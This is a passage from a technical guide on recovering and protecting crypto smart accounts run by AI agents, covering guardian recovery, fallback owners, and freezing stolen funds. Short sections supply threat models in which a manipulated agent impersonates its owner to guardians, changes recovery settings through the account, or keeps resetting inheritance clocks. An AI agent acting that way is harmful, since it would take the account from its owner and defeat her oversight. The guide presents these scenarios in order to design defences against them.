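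For a single owner, a successor address on a spare hardware wallet seems well worth the small trouble, provided that the module supports it.

### Guardians who obstruct

Guardians who can't take over an account may still be able to lock its owner out. They might do this to demand money, or an attacker who controls one guardian might do it to gain time.

In March 2025, OpenZeppelin (2025) audited a recovery feature for accounts on the ZKsync network. Any single guardian could start a recovery, and a new request overwrote the old one. The owner had to wait 24 hours and then complete the recovery within 48 hours. One hostile guardian could block recovery by submitting a wrong key every day, because each request restarted the wait. Nobody could remove that guardian without a working owner key. The developers, Matter Labs, decided against counting guardians' votes in that version and recommended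 that users register a multisig as the guardian.

Code4rena (2025), which runs auditing contests, found a similar weakness in the Swafe wallet, whose guardians submit shares of a secret. The server accepted any valid share for the account without checking that it belonged to the current recovery, so an old share could overwrite a new one and keep the recovery blocked.

Zellic's *Guardians could collude to prevent account recovery* considers a case in a module by the wallet company Biconomy where the owner has lost the key and enough guardians are hostile to meet the approval threshold. If a new recovery request can replace a pending one, the hostile guardians can block recovery forever by restarting the delay before it takes effect. If it can't, whichever group files first gets the account. Biconomy switched to the second rule, and Zellic saw no strong argument for either.

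If a recovery needs more than half the guardians, two rival groups can't both reach the threshold without sharing a member. For example, an honest pair and a hostile pair among four guardians can fight over the account if the threshold is two, but not if it is three. The owner should set a majority threshold, and the recovery module should start the delay only when that many guardians have approved the same new key. Otherwise one guardian can open a request early and the rest can add their votes just before the recovery becomes executable. Sample code published by the security company Cantina allows this because its three-day delay starts with the first guardian's vote.

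Privacy Stewards of Ethereum's *Recovery Lifecycle* allows one recovery at a time and gives each a deadline, after which anyone can clear it. Abandoned requests therefore can't block new ones indefinitely, but a single guardian can apparently still open a recovery for a wrong key and block all others until the deadline.

A recovery module documented on docs.rs lets the owner rank groups of guardians. In its example, a group of friends recovers an account on day 24, and two days later the higher-ranked family group takes it back. Two days of control does little harm if most of the balance takes 28 days to withdraw, but it is long enough to steal money that can be withdrawn immediately.

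### From 24 hours to 14 days

Ethereum's IPTF, which publishes design patterns for institutions, compares recovery delays of 36 hours at Argent and 14 days for Candide's module on Safe. It notes that a longer delay gives a better chance to cancel a recovery but makes recovery slower. Argent elsewhere describes a 48-hour window, and Cometh's *Social recovery* gives a 24-hour delay for its wallet service, with requests expiring after seven days.

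IPTF adds that a 14-day delay favours defence against silent theft of a key. This is doubtful where the owner key alone can cancel a recovery, because the thief then has 14 days to notice the recovery and cancel it. A long delay mainly helps an owner who still has the key but is slow to notice that guardians are taking the account.

An agent account pays an extra price for waiting, because the agent key keeps working in the meantime. If the agent has gone wrong and has a rolling cap of $500 a day, the formula for a leaked agent key gives the most it can lose during the recovery delay:

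| Recovery delay | Most the agent key can move |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | $500 |
| 36 hours | $1,000 |
| 3 days | $1,500 |
| 7 days | $3,500 |
| 14 days | $7,000 |

The time it takes to find the guardians adds to the recovery delay. Two controls can limit the agent's access during this period without shortening the delay. An expiry date on the agent key ends its access even if recovery takes a month. The account can also let a single guardian start a temporary freeze, as Argent's guardians do when the owner asks one to lock the wallet. A freeze can stop the agent within minutes, whereas changing the owner takes days.

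Some designs shorten the delay as more guardians agree. The Unstoppable wallet, which the firm ChainSecurity audited, does this in proportion. If *k* guardians out of *n* are the minimum, the delay with *m* approvals is

delay = *D*ₖ − (*D*ₖ − *D*ₙ) × (*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*)

where *D*ₖ is the delay with the minimum and *D*ₙ the delay if everyone agrees. With five guardians, a minimum of three, and delays of seven days and one day, three approvals mean seven days, four mean four days and five mean one day. This seems a sensible scheme if *D*ₙ is never zero, which is the wallet's default.

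ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Unstoppable Wallet Smart Contracts* (2025) found a serious calculation error in the original code. With ten guardians and a minimum of six, two approvals were enough to start the countdown, and the wait was shorter than with the required six. The developers fixed the error. This is a reason to keep the rule simple, or at least to test recovery on an account holding a few dollars before relying on it.

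For a single owner who gets alerts on a phone, a three-day delay is probably about right. An owner who goes hiking for two weeks without a signal needs a longer delay, or a trusted guardian who can help cancel a recovery.

### Loopring: one guardian service behind 58 wallets

On 9 June 2024 an attacker stole about $5 million from users of Loopring's smart contract wallet by using its recovery process as designed. *Loopring suffers $5 million hack after 'Guardian' two-factor authentication service is compromised* (The Block, 2024) gives the amount. Loopring, which also ran a trading service on Ethereum, controlled the wallet's default guardian, an account called the Official Guardian. This guardian approved a recovery once the user had entered an emailed code.

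Loopring's *Postmortem Incident Report and Path Forward* says that the attacker gained control of the server that stored users' verification details and replaced some of their email addresses with the attacker's own. The attacker then requested recoveries, received the codes and entered them. The Official Guardian approved the recoveries, and the wallets' contracts accepted the attacker as the new owner. Afterwards the attacker restored the original details.

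Of more than 40,000 wallets, 58 lost money, about $86,000 each on average. Most of the 58 had no guardian besides Loopring's. Three or four (the post-mortem gives both figures) had a second guardian, but it was another Loopring wallet whose only guardian was Loopring's. The attacker took over that wallet first, which gave them both votes.

The post-mortem mentions no delay between the guardian's approval and the change of owner. A delay would have helped only if an alert had gone somewhere other than the addresses stored on the hacked server. Malware had been on Loopring's servers since at least 19 April, and the company hadn't fully checked them after losing its own money in an attack that month. Its staff now review every recovery request, and it advises users to have at least three guardians. Loopring told the victims it could do nothing to offset their losses.

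A guardian service can also close. In June 2026 Loopring shut down its exchange, effectively ending the project, according to The Block's *Ethereum zkRollup project Loopring sunsets DEX, citing lack of meaningful adoption* (2026). An account cannot detect that a company on its list of guardians no longer exists.

### Choosing guardians

The Loopring thefts are a reason to keep any one organisation from reaching the threshold alone, but using a recovery service can still be reasonable. Candide suggests two personal guardians plus its own email and text-message service, with a threshold of two. Someone who hacks the service then still needs approval from a person or a device.

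| Guardian | What it is good for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A friend or relative | Recognising the owner's voice | Somebody impersonates the owner, or the friend loses their own key |
| The owner's spare hardware wallet | Working without anybody else | A fire, a burglary, or a flaw shared with the owner's main device |
| A bank or recovery company | Keeping records and checking identity | It closes, refuses, or suffers a break-in |
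| An email or text-message service | Sparing the owner another key | Somebody reads the inbox, takes over the phone number or hacks the service |

Institutions are the natural guardians for a company. IPTF notes that they can act under contracts with agreed response times and shared audit logs, which makes collusion riskier for them than for friends. Blockworks' *Safe social recovery eases private key management* reported that Safe has worked with the digital-asset bank Sygnum and the recovery company Coincover on institutional recovery options. Cometh's service uses Cometh itself as the guardian, which is convenient but shares Loopring's weakness of relying on one guardian if the customer adds no others.

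Candide advises guardians to use fresh addresses that nobody can link to them. Otherwise, an attacker can use the list of guardians on a public blockchain to work out whom to deceive, and hostile guardians may find each other more easily. If guardians use fresh addresses, the owner has to keep a private list of who they are, on paper and away from the agent.

Registering a guardian is risky. According to Cantina, attackers have persuaded users to add an address under the name of someone they knew. The owner should get the address in person or on a call, and ask the guardian to sign a test message with it. Cantina also warns against a loop in which an account is a signer of the multisig that guards it.

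Guardians can also become unavailable over time. A friend who replaced a phone may have lost the key without telling the owner, and IPTF points out that the blockchain doesn't show this. An annual test message would reveal the loss. With three guardians and a threshold of two, the owner can still recover the account if one guardian is missing, but not if two are.

### Keeping the agent out of the guardians

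Social recovery is for a lost or stolen owner key. When only the agent key has leaked, the owner should revoke it and register another, which takes minutes and involves no guardians. Starting a social recovery instead would give the thief days to keep spending and wouldn't cancel the agent key.

The agent is a poor choice of guardian, even though it is always online and already holds a key. A guardian's vote affects the whole account, whereas the agent's key should control only a small allowance. If Priya's agent were one of her three guardians, a stranger who manipulated it would need only one more approval to replace her key. A 2-of-3 account with the agent as an owner has the same weakness.

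The same applies to anything the agent controls, such as an email guardian whose codes go to an inbox the agent can read, a guardian key or synced passkey on the agent's machine, or a second wallet the agent manages. The agent could also email her brother from her own address, say she has lost her phone, and ask him to approve a new key. Guardians should therefore confirm every request by voice or in person, however genuine the email looks, and compare the new key's address with the one the owner reads out. Zhang and colleagues also want guardians to check the account's address and the blockchain before signing.

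Recovery contracts commonly check that an instruction to change guardians or cancel a recovery comes from the account itself, but not which of the account's keys signed it. *ERC-7093* has this check. An agent key that can make the account call any contract can therefore add guardians or cancel Priya's recovery without being a guardian. The agent's list of permitted calls should exclude the recovery module and the account's own settings.

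The agent can usefully watch for a recovery and tell Priya, but it shouldn't be her only alert.

### Clearing old permissions after a recovery

Replacing the owner key leaves the rest of the account's settings in place. This is useful after a loss because the agent can keep paying bills, but it is dangerous after a theft because the thief may have used the old key to register an agent key, install a module or add a guardian. The thief can wait for the recovery to finish and use whichever of these the new owner missed.

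The most serious finding in Ackee Blockchain's 2024 audit of the module was that other modules on the same Safe could be used to gain ownership of that Safe. Agent permissions also have to be removed separately. Alchemy's *Removing Session Keys* gives a specific command for cancelling the kind of limited key an agent uses. On Base, a spend permission that the old owner approved stays valid until somebody revokes it or it expires, because the contract doesn't check whether the key that approved it still controls the account.

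A new owner who suspects theft should do the following as soon as the recovery completes, preferably in a single transaction so that the thief has no time to react:

1. Revoke every agent key and spend permission, including the familiar ones, and remove any module that isn't needed.
2. Check the guardians and their threshold, and replace any guardian who approved something they shouldn't have.
3. Set old token approvals to zero, and skip any payments still waiting in a delay queue.
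4. Repeat this on every blockchain where the account has the same address.
5. Register a new agent key, with a low cap for the first week.

Uninstalling a module doesn't always clear its records. In the ZKsync code, a pending recovery survived when the owner removed the recovery feature. If the owner reinstalled the feature soon enough, whoever had started the recovery could complete it without a new waiting period. Matter Labs fixed this. ChainSecurity found that recovery proposals in the Unstoppable wallet survived a change of owner, and this has also been corrected. The new owner should therefore cancel any pending recovery before removing or replacing the module.

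## Fallback ownership when the owners stop responding

Guardians can replace a lost key only if somebody asks them to. Suppose the company that Ana, Ben and Chloe run closes down. Ben wipes the laptop that held his key, Chloe forgets her device's PIN, and Ana assumes the others have dealt with the account. The agent still has its $500 daily allowance, so it keeps renewing subscriptions and buying data. A few old customers also keep paying into the account. The payments look the same as last month's, so no monitor raises an alarm. Even if Ana notices, she can't cancel the allowance, because that takes two signatures.

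A fallback owner is an account that the owners name in advance to take over if they stop responding. To do so, it only has to challenge them and get no reply, whatever the reason for their silence.

### A challenge and a deadline

The idea began with shared accounts. Suppose three partners want to spend their bitcoin only when all three agree, but don't want one lost key to lock up the money. No quorum can do both, because if two partners could spend when the third key was missing, they could also pretend that it was missing. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018) proposed a test of whether the third partner can still respond. The other two accuse her of being unresponsive, and she then has about 24 hours to spend a coin worth 0.00001 bitcoin. The transaction that would give them the fund must also spend that coin, so it becomes invalid if she spends it first.

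Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026) describes a version for Safe accounts that needs no special coin:

1. The owners enable the module, name a fallback owner and choose a response period.
2. The fallback owner issues a challenge, and the module records the time. Nobody else can do this, and only one challenge can be open at once.
3. If enough owners can still sign, they run a short, fixed transaction that cancels the challenge.
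4. If the response period ends without a reply, the fallback owner can claim the account. The module then removes the old owners, makes the fallback owner the sole owner with a quorum of one, and removes any guard.

The guard is removed because a faulty one may be the reason the owners couldn't act, and it would block the new owner too. The quorum of one is less risky if the fallback owner is itself a multisig, as Optimism recommends, because several people then have to agree on each transaction. The new owner is responsible for installing a working set of owners.

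Optimism's list of what a takeover changes doesn't include modules, so the agent's allowance presumably stays in force afterward. The new owner should cancel the allowance immediately, then make the same checks as after a social recovery.

Optimism's earlier module tracked each owner's activity and removed anyone inactive for too long. Optimism's *Safe Contract Extensions* explains that an owner counted as active after signing a transaction or sending a special check-in. Having to stay active was a nuisance for owners who served mainly as backups. The module also didn't remove hostile owners who checked in on time but refused to sign anything else.

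The new module requires the whole quorum to reply to a challenge, so honest owners can break a deadlock by refusing to sign the reply. In a 5-of-7 account, three hostile owners can block every transaction, but they can't answer a challenge without two of the other four. Optimism gives 4-of-7 as another example, but there refusing to sign helps only if keys are also missing, because three hostile owners can't block the other four, and four hostile owners can sign whatever they like.

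### Why the response period is at least twice the delay

The reply to a challenge is an ordinary transaction signed by the owners. If the account also has Optimism's timelock guard, the reply has to wait like any other transaction. Optimism therefore requires the response period to be at least twice the execution delay. With a delay of three days and a response period of six, the latest workable reply looks like this:

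| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, noon | The fallback owner issues a challenge |
| Monday to Thursday | The owners notice it, agree that they are still in control, and sign a reply |
| Thursday, shortly before noon | They schedule the reply with the guard |
| Sunday, shortly before noon | The delay ends, and an owner runs the reply |
| Sunday, noon | The fallback owner could have claimed the account |

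With a response period of only three days, the owners would have had to schedule the reply the moment the challenge appeared. In general, their time to react is the response period minus the delay, and the rule makes this at least as long as the delay. That is generous when the delay is three days but poor when it is short. A 12-hour delay permits a 24-hour response period, which leaves 12 hours, possibly overnight, to notice the challenge and collect signatures. Owners with a short delay should set a response period well above the minimum.

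A thief with one owner key can also use up the time by cancelling the owners' reply just before it runs. If the owners schedule a reply on Monday evening and the thief cancels it on Thursday evening, a second reply wouldn't be ready until Sunday evening, hours after the deadline. The owners can prevent this by scheduling two slightly different replies on Monday. The first cancellation takes one signature but the second takes two, so the thief can cancel only one reply.

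The module accepts a reply after the deadline as long as the fallback owner hasn't yet claimed the account, so an honest fallback owner who sees a reply waiting in the queue should not claim the account.

*Optimism SaferSafes Security Review* (MiloTruck and R0bert, 2025) found that the contract checked the rule only while the guard was on. Owners with a six-day response period could switch the guard off, raise the delay to seven days and switch the guard back on. Any reply would then have been ready a day late, and the fallback owner could have taken the account from owners who were trying to respond. Optimism fixed this flaw.

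The other problem arose when owners disabled the module during a challenge. The clock kept running, so if they re-enabled the module after the deadline, the fallback owner could take over at once, even though the owners had just proved they could sign. Optimism dealt with this by instructing owners to clear the module's settings when they disable it.

### Signatures from before the takeover

Removing the guard also removes the protection against transactions that the owners signed and then cancelled. Those signatures are invalid while the fallback owner is the sole owner, because a Safe accepts signatures only from its current owners. They can become valid again once the fallback owner adds back some of the previous owners.

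Suppose somebody tricks Ana, Ben and Chloe, who each hold a key to a 3-of-5 account, into signing a transfer to a thief. Another owner cancels it. Months later, Chloe and the other two owners lose their keys, and the fallback owner takes over. It reinstates Ana and Ben, adds a new colleague and sets the quorum at two. The stored transfer still carries Ana's and Ben's signatures, which are now enough. If its sequence number hasn't passed, anyone who kept a copy can run it, and no guard will delay it. Lowering the quorum can also make it possible to run transactions that never had enough signatures.

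The remedy is again to run empty transactions, this time until the account's sequence number is past that of every transaction the old owners may have signed. If the next number is 41 and the highest signed one is 44, that takes four empty transactions. These should run before any old owner returns. Optimism advises choosing a fallback owner that can batch transactions, so that the takeover and the empty transactions happen together.

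### Waiting for silence without asking

Most inheritance tools for cryptocurrency measure how long the owner has been inactive, without issuing a challenge. Such a tool is called a dead man's switch. *Dead Man's Switch Module*, a post on Safe's forum, offers one in which the owner names an heir and a period, such as 90 days. Each transaction signed by the owners restarts the period, and if it runs out, the heir can become sole owner. The code had not yet been audited, and its developers describe the module as a time-locked root key. The module also occupies the Safe's guard slot, so it can't simply run beside a timelock guard.

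What counts as activity matters far more for an agent account than for a personal wallet. Rhinestone's *Deadman Switch*, a module for smart contract accounts, records the time whenever anyone uses the account. An agent that makes 50 payments a day would restart the heir's waiting period about every half hour on average, so the heir could still be waiting years after the owner died. A thief with the agent key could also keep the heir out by making one tiny payment a month.

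An agent's payment shows only that a program is running and has a key. Only the owner key should reset the clock, and the agent must not hold that key or be able to use it. The forum module works for an agent that pays through a separate module, because Safe guards don't check those payments. It would fail if the agent's key were an owner key on an account with a quorum of one. The heir's use of the account shouldn't reset the clock either. Ackee Blockchain's *Rhinestone Core Modules Audit Summary* (2024) recommended that Rhinestone prevent this.

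But counting only the owner key creates the opposite problem. An agent account is designed so that the owner rarely has to sign anything, so 90 days without an owner signature may mean that everything is working well. The forum module has a check-in command for this, but the owner has to remember to use it. Having the agent send the check-ins would bring back the first problem.

A challenge avoids both problems. One reply in the forum thread *Social Recovery Module* argues for it because owners then don't need to make pointless transactions just to look active. Bitkey, a consumer bitcoin wallet, works this way. Bitkey's *Can a beneficiary initiate an inheritance claim before I die* says a beneficiary can start a claim at any time, and the owner gets regular alerts and has six months to cancel.

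The table gives the most that an agent with a rolling cap of $500 a day could spend during each wait.

| Design | What the clock measures | Wait | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism's module | Time since the challenge | 6 days in the example above | $3,000 |
| Bitkey | Time since the claim | Six months | About $91,000 |
| *Dead Man's Switch Module* | Time since the owners last signed | 90 days in its example | $45,000 |
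| Rhinestone | Time since anyone used the account | Set by the owner | Everything, because each payment restarts the clock |

The $3,000 figure understates what the agent could spend under the challenge, because the fallback owner first has to notice that something is wrong, which could take months. An expiry date on the agent key is better protection here. With a 30-day expiry, the agent can spend at most $15,000.

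### A dishonest fallback owner

A fallback owner who wants to steal the account has to issue a public challenge and then wait. Owners who are watching can cancel the challenge, but the fallback owner can issue another. Any change to the module's settings also cancels an open challenge, so the owners can stop the attempt and remove the attacker in one transaction by naming a different fallback owner.

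The bigger danger is a fallback owner who colludes with some of the other owners. Taking over a 5-of-7 account normally requires five keys, but a dishonest fallback owner needs only three owners who refuse to sign the reply. Bron, another wallet company, similarly warns in *Inheritance* that guardians who are also heirs can complete the inheritance process without the owner if the owner misses every notification.

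The fallback owner also shouldn't be somebody whose approval the account already needs. Optimism's own set-up has this weakness. L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*, a profile by a site that tracks Ethereum-linked blockchains, shows that upgrades to Optimism's contracts need approval from both the Optimism Foundation and a 13-member Security Council. In autumn 2026 the council still used the older module, which removes members who have been inactive for three months and eight days. If fewer than eight remain, the Foundation's account takes over the council's, which would give the Foundation control of both approvals.

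Optimism suggests that the fallback owner be a better-protected multisig in the same company, or one that a trusted outside organisation runs. It acknowledges that the strongest account has nothing stronger to fall back on, and proposes that two such accounts with separate owners could be each other's fallback. For a small company, a multisig held by its accountant, its solicitor and an outside director might work. Each of them can ask around before agreeing to a takeover.

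### An owner on holiday, and a challenge nobody sees

Silence doesn't prove that an owner has died. Prost (2026), in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets*, points out that a short wait can trigger the inheritance of somebody who is travelling or in hospital, while a long one delays every genuine heir. A reasonable response period is at least

longest absence + time to check and sign + execution delay

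where an absence means any time when too few owners can be reached to form a quorum. If two of three owners go away together for ten days, need a day to sign, and have a three-day delay, the period should be at least 14 days. The owners could shorten the period by making sure that two of them are never out of reach together.

In Prost's own proposal, silence at the last step stops the process instead of letting it continue. After the waiting period, somebody who holds a special physical object must confirm the death, or nothing changes. The security arguments are informal and nobody has tested the physical object, but an agent account can use the same principle by requiring the fallback owner to phone the owners and their families before claiming the account.

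A challenge is recorded on a blockchain, and Optimism's module doesn't notify anyone, so somebody has to set up alerts. For the older module, OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, sends warnings 14 days, 7 days and 1 day before an owner's time runs out. Bitkey advises its customers to turn on every contact channel and keep their contact details up to date. An agent account's alerts should go to at least two people, on devices that the agent can't use.

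If the owners miss the whole period, the result is hard to undo. Bitkey's *The inheritance claim has been approved* tells owners in this position to move their money to a new wallet before the beneficiary takes it, because the company can't cancel the claim or reverse a transfer. After a takeover under Optimism's module, the old owners can't sign anything and can only ask the new owner to give the account back.

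The easiest safeguard is a yearly drill in which the fallback owner starts a real challenge without warning and the owners have to cancel it. The drill tests the alerts and the owners' keys. It also shows whether the fallback owner, the only one who can start a challenge, still has a working key.

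## Freezing and returning assets that have left the account

An owner who regains control of an account after a theft gets back only what is left in it. The owner's keys, guardians and delays have no effect on assets that have moved to other accounts. To recover those, the owner needs help from someone who can control them there, and for some assets only the thief can.

### Who can still act

| Party | What it can do | When it can't help |
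|---|---|---|
| The issuer of a stablecoin | Block an address, so that the tokens in it can't move | The thief has already swapped the tokens |
| An exchange that holds the money | Freeze the thief's balance | The thief never deposits there |
| The people who run a blockchain | Refuse an address's transactions, or change the software to move its balance | Few blockchains allow this, and only large thefts prompt it |
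| A court | Order any of these parties, or a known recipient, to act | Nobody within its reach controls the asset |
| The recipient | Sign a payment back | The recipient refuses, or has spent the money |

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. The token's contract includes a blocklist, which the issuer can edit, and rejects any transfer from a listed address. If the issuer lists a thief's address, the thief keeps the key and the balance but can't send the tokens. On Ethereum, Tether can also destroy a blocked balance of its stablecoin, USDT, and issue the same amount to the victim.

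Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out that SOL and TRX, the currencies of Solana and Tron, don't either, so the only obstacle for a thief who holds them is an exchange that won't accept them. An exchange keeps its customers' coins in its own accounts and records each customer's share in a database, so it can freeze any kind of coin once the thief has deposited it.

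On most blockchains, nobody can freeze an individual address. The exchange Bybit, the victim of the 2025 theft, examined 166 blockchains. DailyCoin's *16 Major Blockchains Can Freeze User Funds* reports that 16 could already freeze addresses and another 19 could with minor changes. Sui is one of the 16. In May 2025, a thief took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, and the blockchain's validators froze $162 million of it. According to CoinGape, about 90.9% of the validators later voted to recover the frozen money, which went to a multisig wallet belonging to Cetus.

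A court can't sign a transaction, so it can freeze or return assets only by ordering someone who can. English courts have granted freezing orders against unidentified thieves, and the owner can serve these orders on an exchange where the coins turn up. If an agent has lost $1,000, the legal fees would exceed the loss.

### Seventeen minutes

The security firm Blockaid examined 60 attacks from January to August 2026, with losses of about $1.18 billion. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* reports that the thieves first moved the money after a median of 17 minutes. Of the 59 cases with data, 40 took less than an hour and 13 less than a minute. The owner in the earlier overnight example, who needed nine and a half hours to cancel a payment, would have been too late in most of these cases.

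Circle can still freeze stolen USDC after a thief moves it to another address, because it can block the new address as easily as the first. Once the thief swaps the USDC for something like ether, Circle can no longer freeze the stolen funds.

Global Ledger, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, measured how long thieves took to reach an exchange, a similar service or a mixer, which pools many people's coins to hide who owns which. For the first half of 2026, Sypalo and Syrotin put the average at 75.5 hours after the theft became public, up from 50.8 hours a year earlier. Thefts took 17.7 hours on average to become public, so the average time from the theft itself was about four days. A few patient thieves probably raise that average considerably. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) found that in about 76% of hacks, the thief had moved money before anyone reported the theft,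 in one case after two seconds.

### Why recovery figures differ

By 2 September, victims of the 60 attacks in Blockaid's study had got back $9.8 million, or 0.8% of their losses. Another $81.4 million was frozen but not yet returned. Only five of the attacks led to any freeze or recovery.

Sypalo and Syrotin's figure is much higher. They counted 224 incidents with total losses of $1.32 billion, of which 10.86%, or about $143 million, was recovered. Some money was recovered in 16 of the incidents.

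Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as returned. Blockaid separates returned money from frozen money, and together they total $91.2 million, or 7.7% of losses. Sypalo and Syrotin don't define successful recovery, but their examples include $71 million that was still frozen when they wrote. That sum alone is 5.4% of their total. Global Ledger's data for 2025 separates the two, and BeInCrypto reports 9.52% frozen and 6.52% returned.

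The samples also differ, with Blockaid's covering two more months but about a quarter as many attacks. The counts can diverge widely, as with the theft from Resolv, a stablecoin project. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* says Blockaid valued the theft at $80 million in an earlier report, while Sypalo and Syrotin say the attacker kept a reward of about 10% and returned the rest. If both are right, about $72 million came back from Resolv alone, seven times what Blockaid counts as returned across all 60 attacks. The 60 may not include Resolv. Alternatively, since the attacker had created unbacked tokens, one firm may have counted their face value and the other what they sold for.

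Both firms sell security services, and each benefits from the figure it reports. A low recovery rate is a reason to buy tools that prevent theft, as Blockaid's do, while a higher one makes tracing software like Global Ledger's look more useful. Most of the losses in both samples came from large thefts, which attract investigators and publicity, so the owner of an agent account who loses $2,000 will probably recover a smaller share than either firm reports.

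### Arbitrum moves a thief's ether

On 18 April 2026 a thief forged a message between two blockchains and took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service that lets people earn a return on ether. Selling all the stolen tokens, which KelpDAO issues, would have crashed their price, so the thief deposited some as collateral with the lending service Aave and borrowed other assets against them. Blockaid's *How a Single LayerZero DVN Compromise Drained $292M from KelpDAO* explains that this left Aave with loans it couldn't recover in the normal way.

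Some of the proceeds were on Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council can change the contracts that connect the two in an emergency. Sypalo and Syrotin describe how it used this power:

1. The council temporarily replaced one of Arbitrum's core contracts on Ethereum.
2. The new version let the council send an instruction to Arbitrum that appeared to come from the thief's address.
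3. That instruction moved $71 million to an address that nobody can spend from.
4. The council restored the original contract and left the future of the money to a later governance decision.

The ether on Arbitrum moved without a signature from the thief's key, which was still secret. This was possible because Arbitrum keeps its own ledger, under rules that the council can change. There is no such council for ether held directly on Ethereum.

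The intervention saved about a quarter of the loss, and only because the thief had left that part on Arbitrum for two or three days. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported on 21 April that about $175 million was moving through THORChain and other services, and that activity had picked up shortly after Arbitrum acted. The timing doesn't prove that the freeze caused the increase, but a partial freeze does warn the thief, so whoever coordinates one should try to reach every freezable balance at once.

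### Circle waits for an order

A freeze might still have helped after the Drift theft that month. Laundering continued for several hours after the thieves had emptied the exchange, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Circle declined to freeze the stolen USDC without an order from a court or law enforcement. Tether provided $127.5 million to help compensate users, but this recovered none of the stolen funds. By September, about $229 million from the theft was still traceable, including some 107,000 ETH in three known addresses, but nobody could freeze it.

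In October, Circle froze more than $800 million within hours of a theft from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Boston 25 News' *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* quotes Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, as saying that the company had acted "in coordination with law enforcement". Circle may have had the same policy during both thefts, and the outcomes may have differed because of how fast the police got involved. That would put small victims at a disadvantage. An owner can file a police report within minutes and send Circle the reference number, but few police forces will act on a $3,000 theft that day.

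### Bitget and Binance

Two thefts from exchanges, five weeks apart, had very different outcomes.

| | Bitget, 24 September 2026 | Binance, 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $387.5 million | About $6.3 billion |
| How fast it left | 23 transfers over three hours | Mostly within 20 minutes |
| Frozen | $318,000 (0.08%) | About $2.85 billion (45%) |
| Who froze it | Circle and Tether | Mainly Tether, Circle and two other issuers |

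The Bitget figure comes from White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*, which reports that the thieves had swapped the vast majority of the money for currencies with no issuer. About 41% had left as XRP, the XRP Ledger's own currency. Bitget's chief executive publicly asked THORChain to freeze the money passing through it. THORChain declined, according to CoinGape's *Chainalysis AI Compresses $387M Bitget Trace*. The tracing firm Chainalysis used AI to match the thieves' transfers between blockchains in under ten minutes, which would have taken people more than 20 hours, but the tracing didn't give anyone the power to stop the money.

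Binance's incident report lists $2.85 billion as "frozen or intercepted", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). TRM Labs put the total at about $2.7 billion, nearly all of it stablecoins. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports TRM's estimate that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin.

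The thieves probably still held so many stablecoins when the freeze came because they had stolen more than they could sell in time. Swapping a billion dollars in a few minutes would run out of buyers and crash the price. *Binance's $6.3bn hack exposes crypto's dependence on the middlemen* (The National, 2026) reports that they partly got around this three minutes before Tether's freeze, by depositing $60 million of USDT with Aave and borrowing about $45 million of ether against it. The USDT is now frozen, but the ether isn't.

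A thief who takes $5,000 of USDC from an agent account doesn't need such a trick, because one ordinary swap takes seconds and hardly moves the price. The 45% frozen at Binance is therefore a poor guide to what the owner of a small account can expect.

Official warnings also came too late for some of the money. Two days after the Binance theft, the FBI published 608 Ethereum addresses, 19 Bitcoin addresses and one Solana address, and urged services to block them. The list had no Tron addresses, although the thieves had laundered about $242 million on Tron in roughly those two days. The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026) reports that a THORChain co-founder didn't commit its operators to blocking the listed addresses. By then a refund error had made THORChain pause most of its trading, which stopped the thieves as well as other users.

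Binance says it has replenished 98% of the affected assets. Onchain Diary, writing when the figure was 90%, stresses that this money came from Binance's own reserves and funds, so it restored the company's balance sheet without recovering any of the stolen coins. The distinction matters more to people who run their own agent accounts, with no company to cover their losses, than to Binance's customers.

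### Takers who give it back

Sometimes the person who took the money returns it. An attacker drained about $3.8 million from Near Intents, a service for swaps between blockchains. The company posted return addresses and a message that began "We have identified you, sir", and the attacker sent everything back the next day (White, *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets*).

Some people who take funds return most of them and keep a share. In September 2026, self-described whitehats (security researchers who break in to protect a system) withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin from the Liquid Network, a bitcoin-linked blockchain, then returned 3,400 and kept about 600. In three other cases from the first half of 2026, including Resolv, the attackers kept about 10%.

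A 10% reward for returning stolen money is rarely worth it to a thief on the money alone. The Binance thieves lost about 12% to fees and poor prices on THORChain and kept the other 88%. With the same losses, a thief who ignores the risk of prison does better by taking the reward only if the chance of getting away with the theft is below about 11%. So most people who return money probably do it because they fear being identified, and a reward gives them a respectable way to do it.

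The owner of an agent account can try the same approach by attaching a message to a tiny payment to the thief's address. The owner should write it personally, because an agent shouldn't negotiate with someone who has just fooled it. The message will also attract impostors who claim to have the money or offer to recover it for an upfront fee.

### Payments built to be reversible

Some payment methods are designed to allow reversal. Card payments are the most familiar, and customers usually have about 120 days to dispute one. Some merchants prefer stablecoins partly to avoid such disputes.

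An escrow contract can give a blockchain payment a similar window:

1. The agent pays $200 into the contract, which records the seller, a refund address and a release date seven days away.
2. The seller delivers.
3. If nobody objects by the release date, the seller can withdraw the money.
4. If the owner objects, an arbiter named in advance sends the money either to the seller or to the refund address.

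In 2025 Circle published a contract of this kind called Refund Protocol. Its arbiter can't send the money anywhere else, so a corrupt arbiter could decide a dispute wrongly but couldn't simply steal the money.

When an agent account pays through escrow, the refund address should belong to the owner, because if the agent's key has leaked, a refund to the agent's address goes to the thief. The agent shouldn't be able to release the money early, because an attacker who manipulates the agent could then make it do so. The account's rules must also force payments to new recipients through escrow, since a thief who can make ordinary transfers will bypass it.

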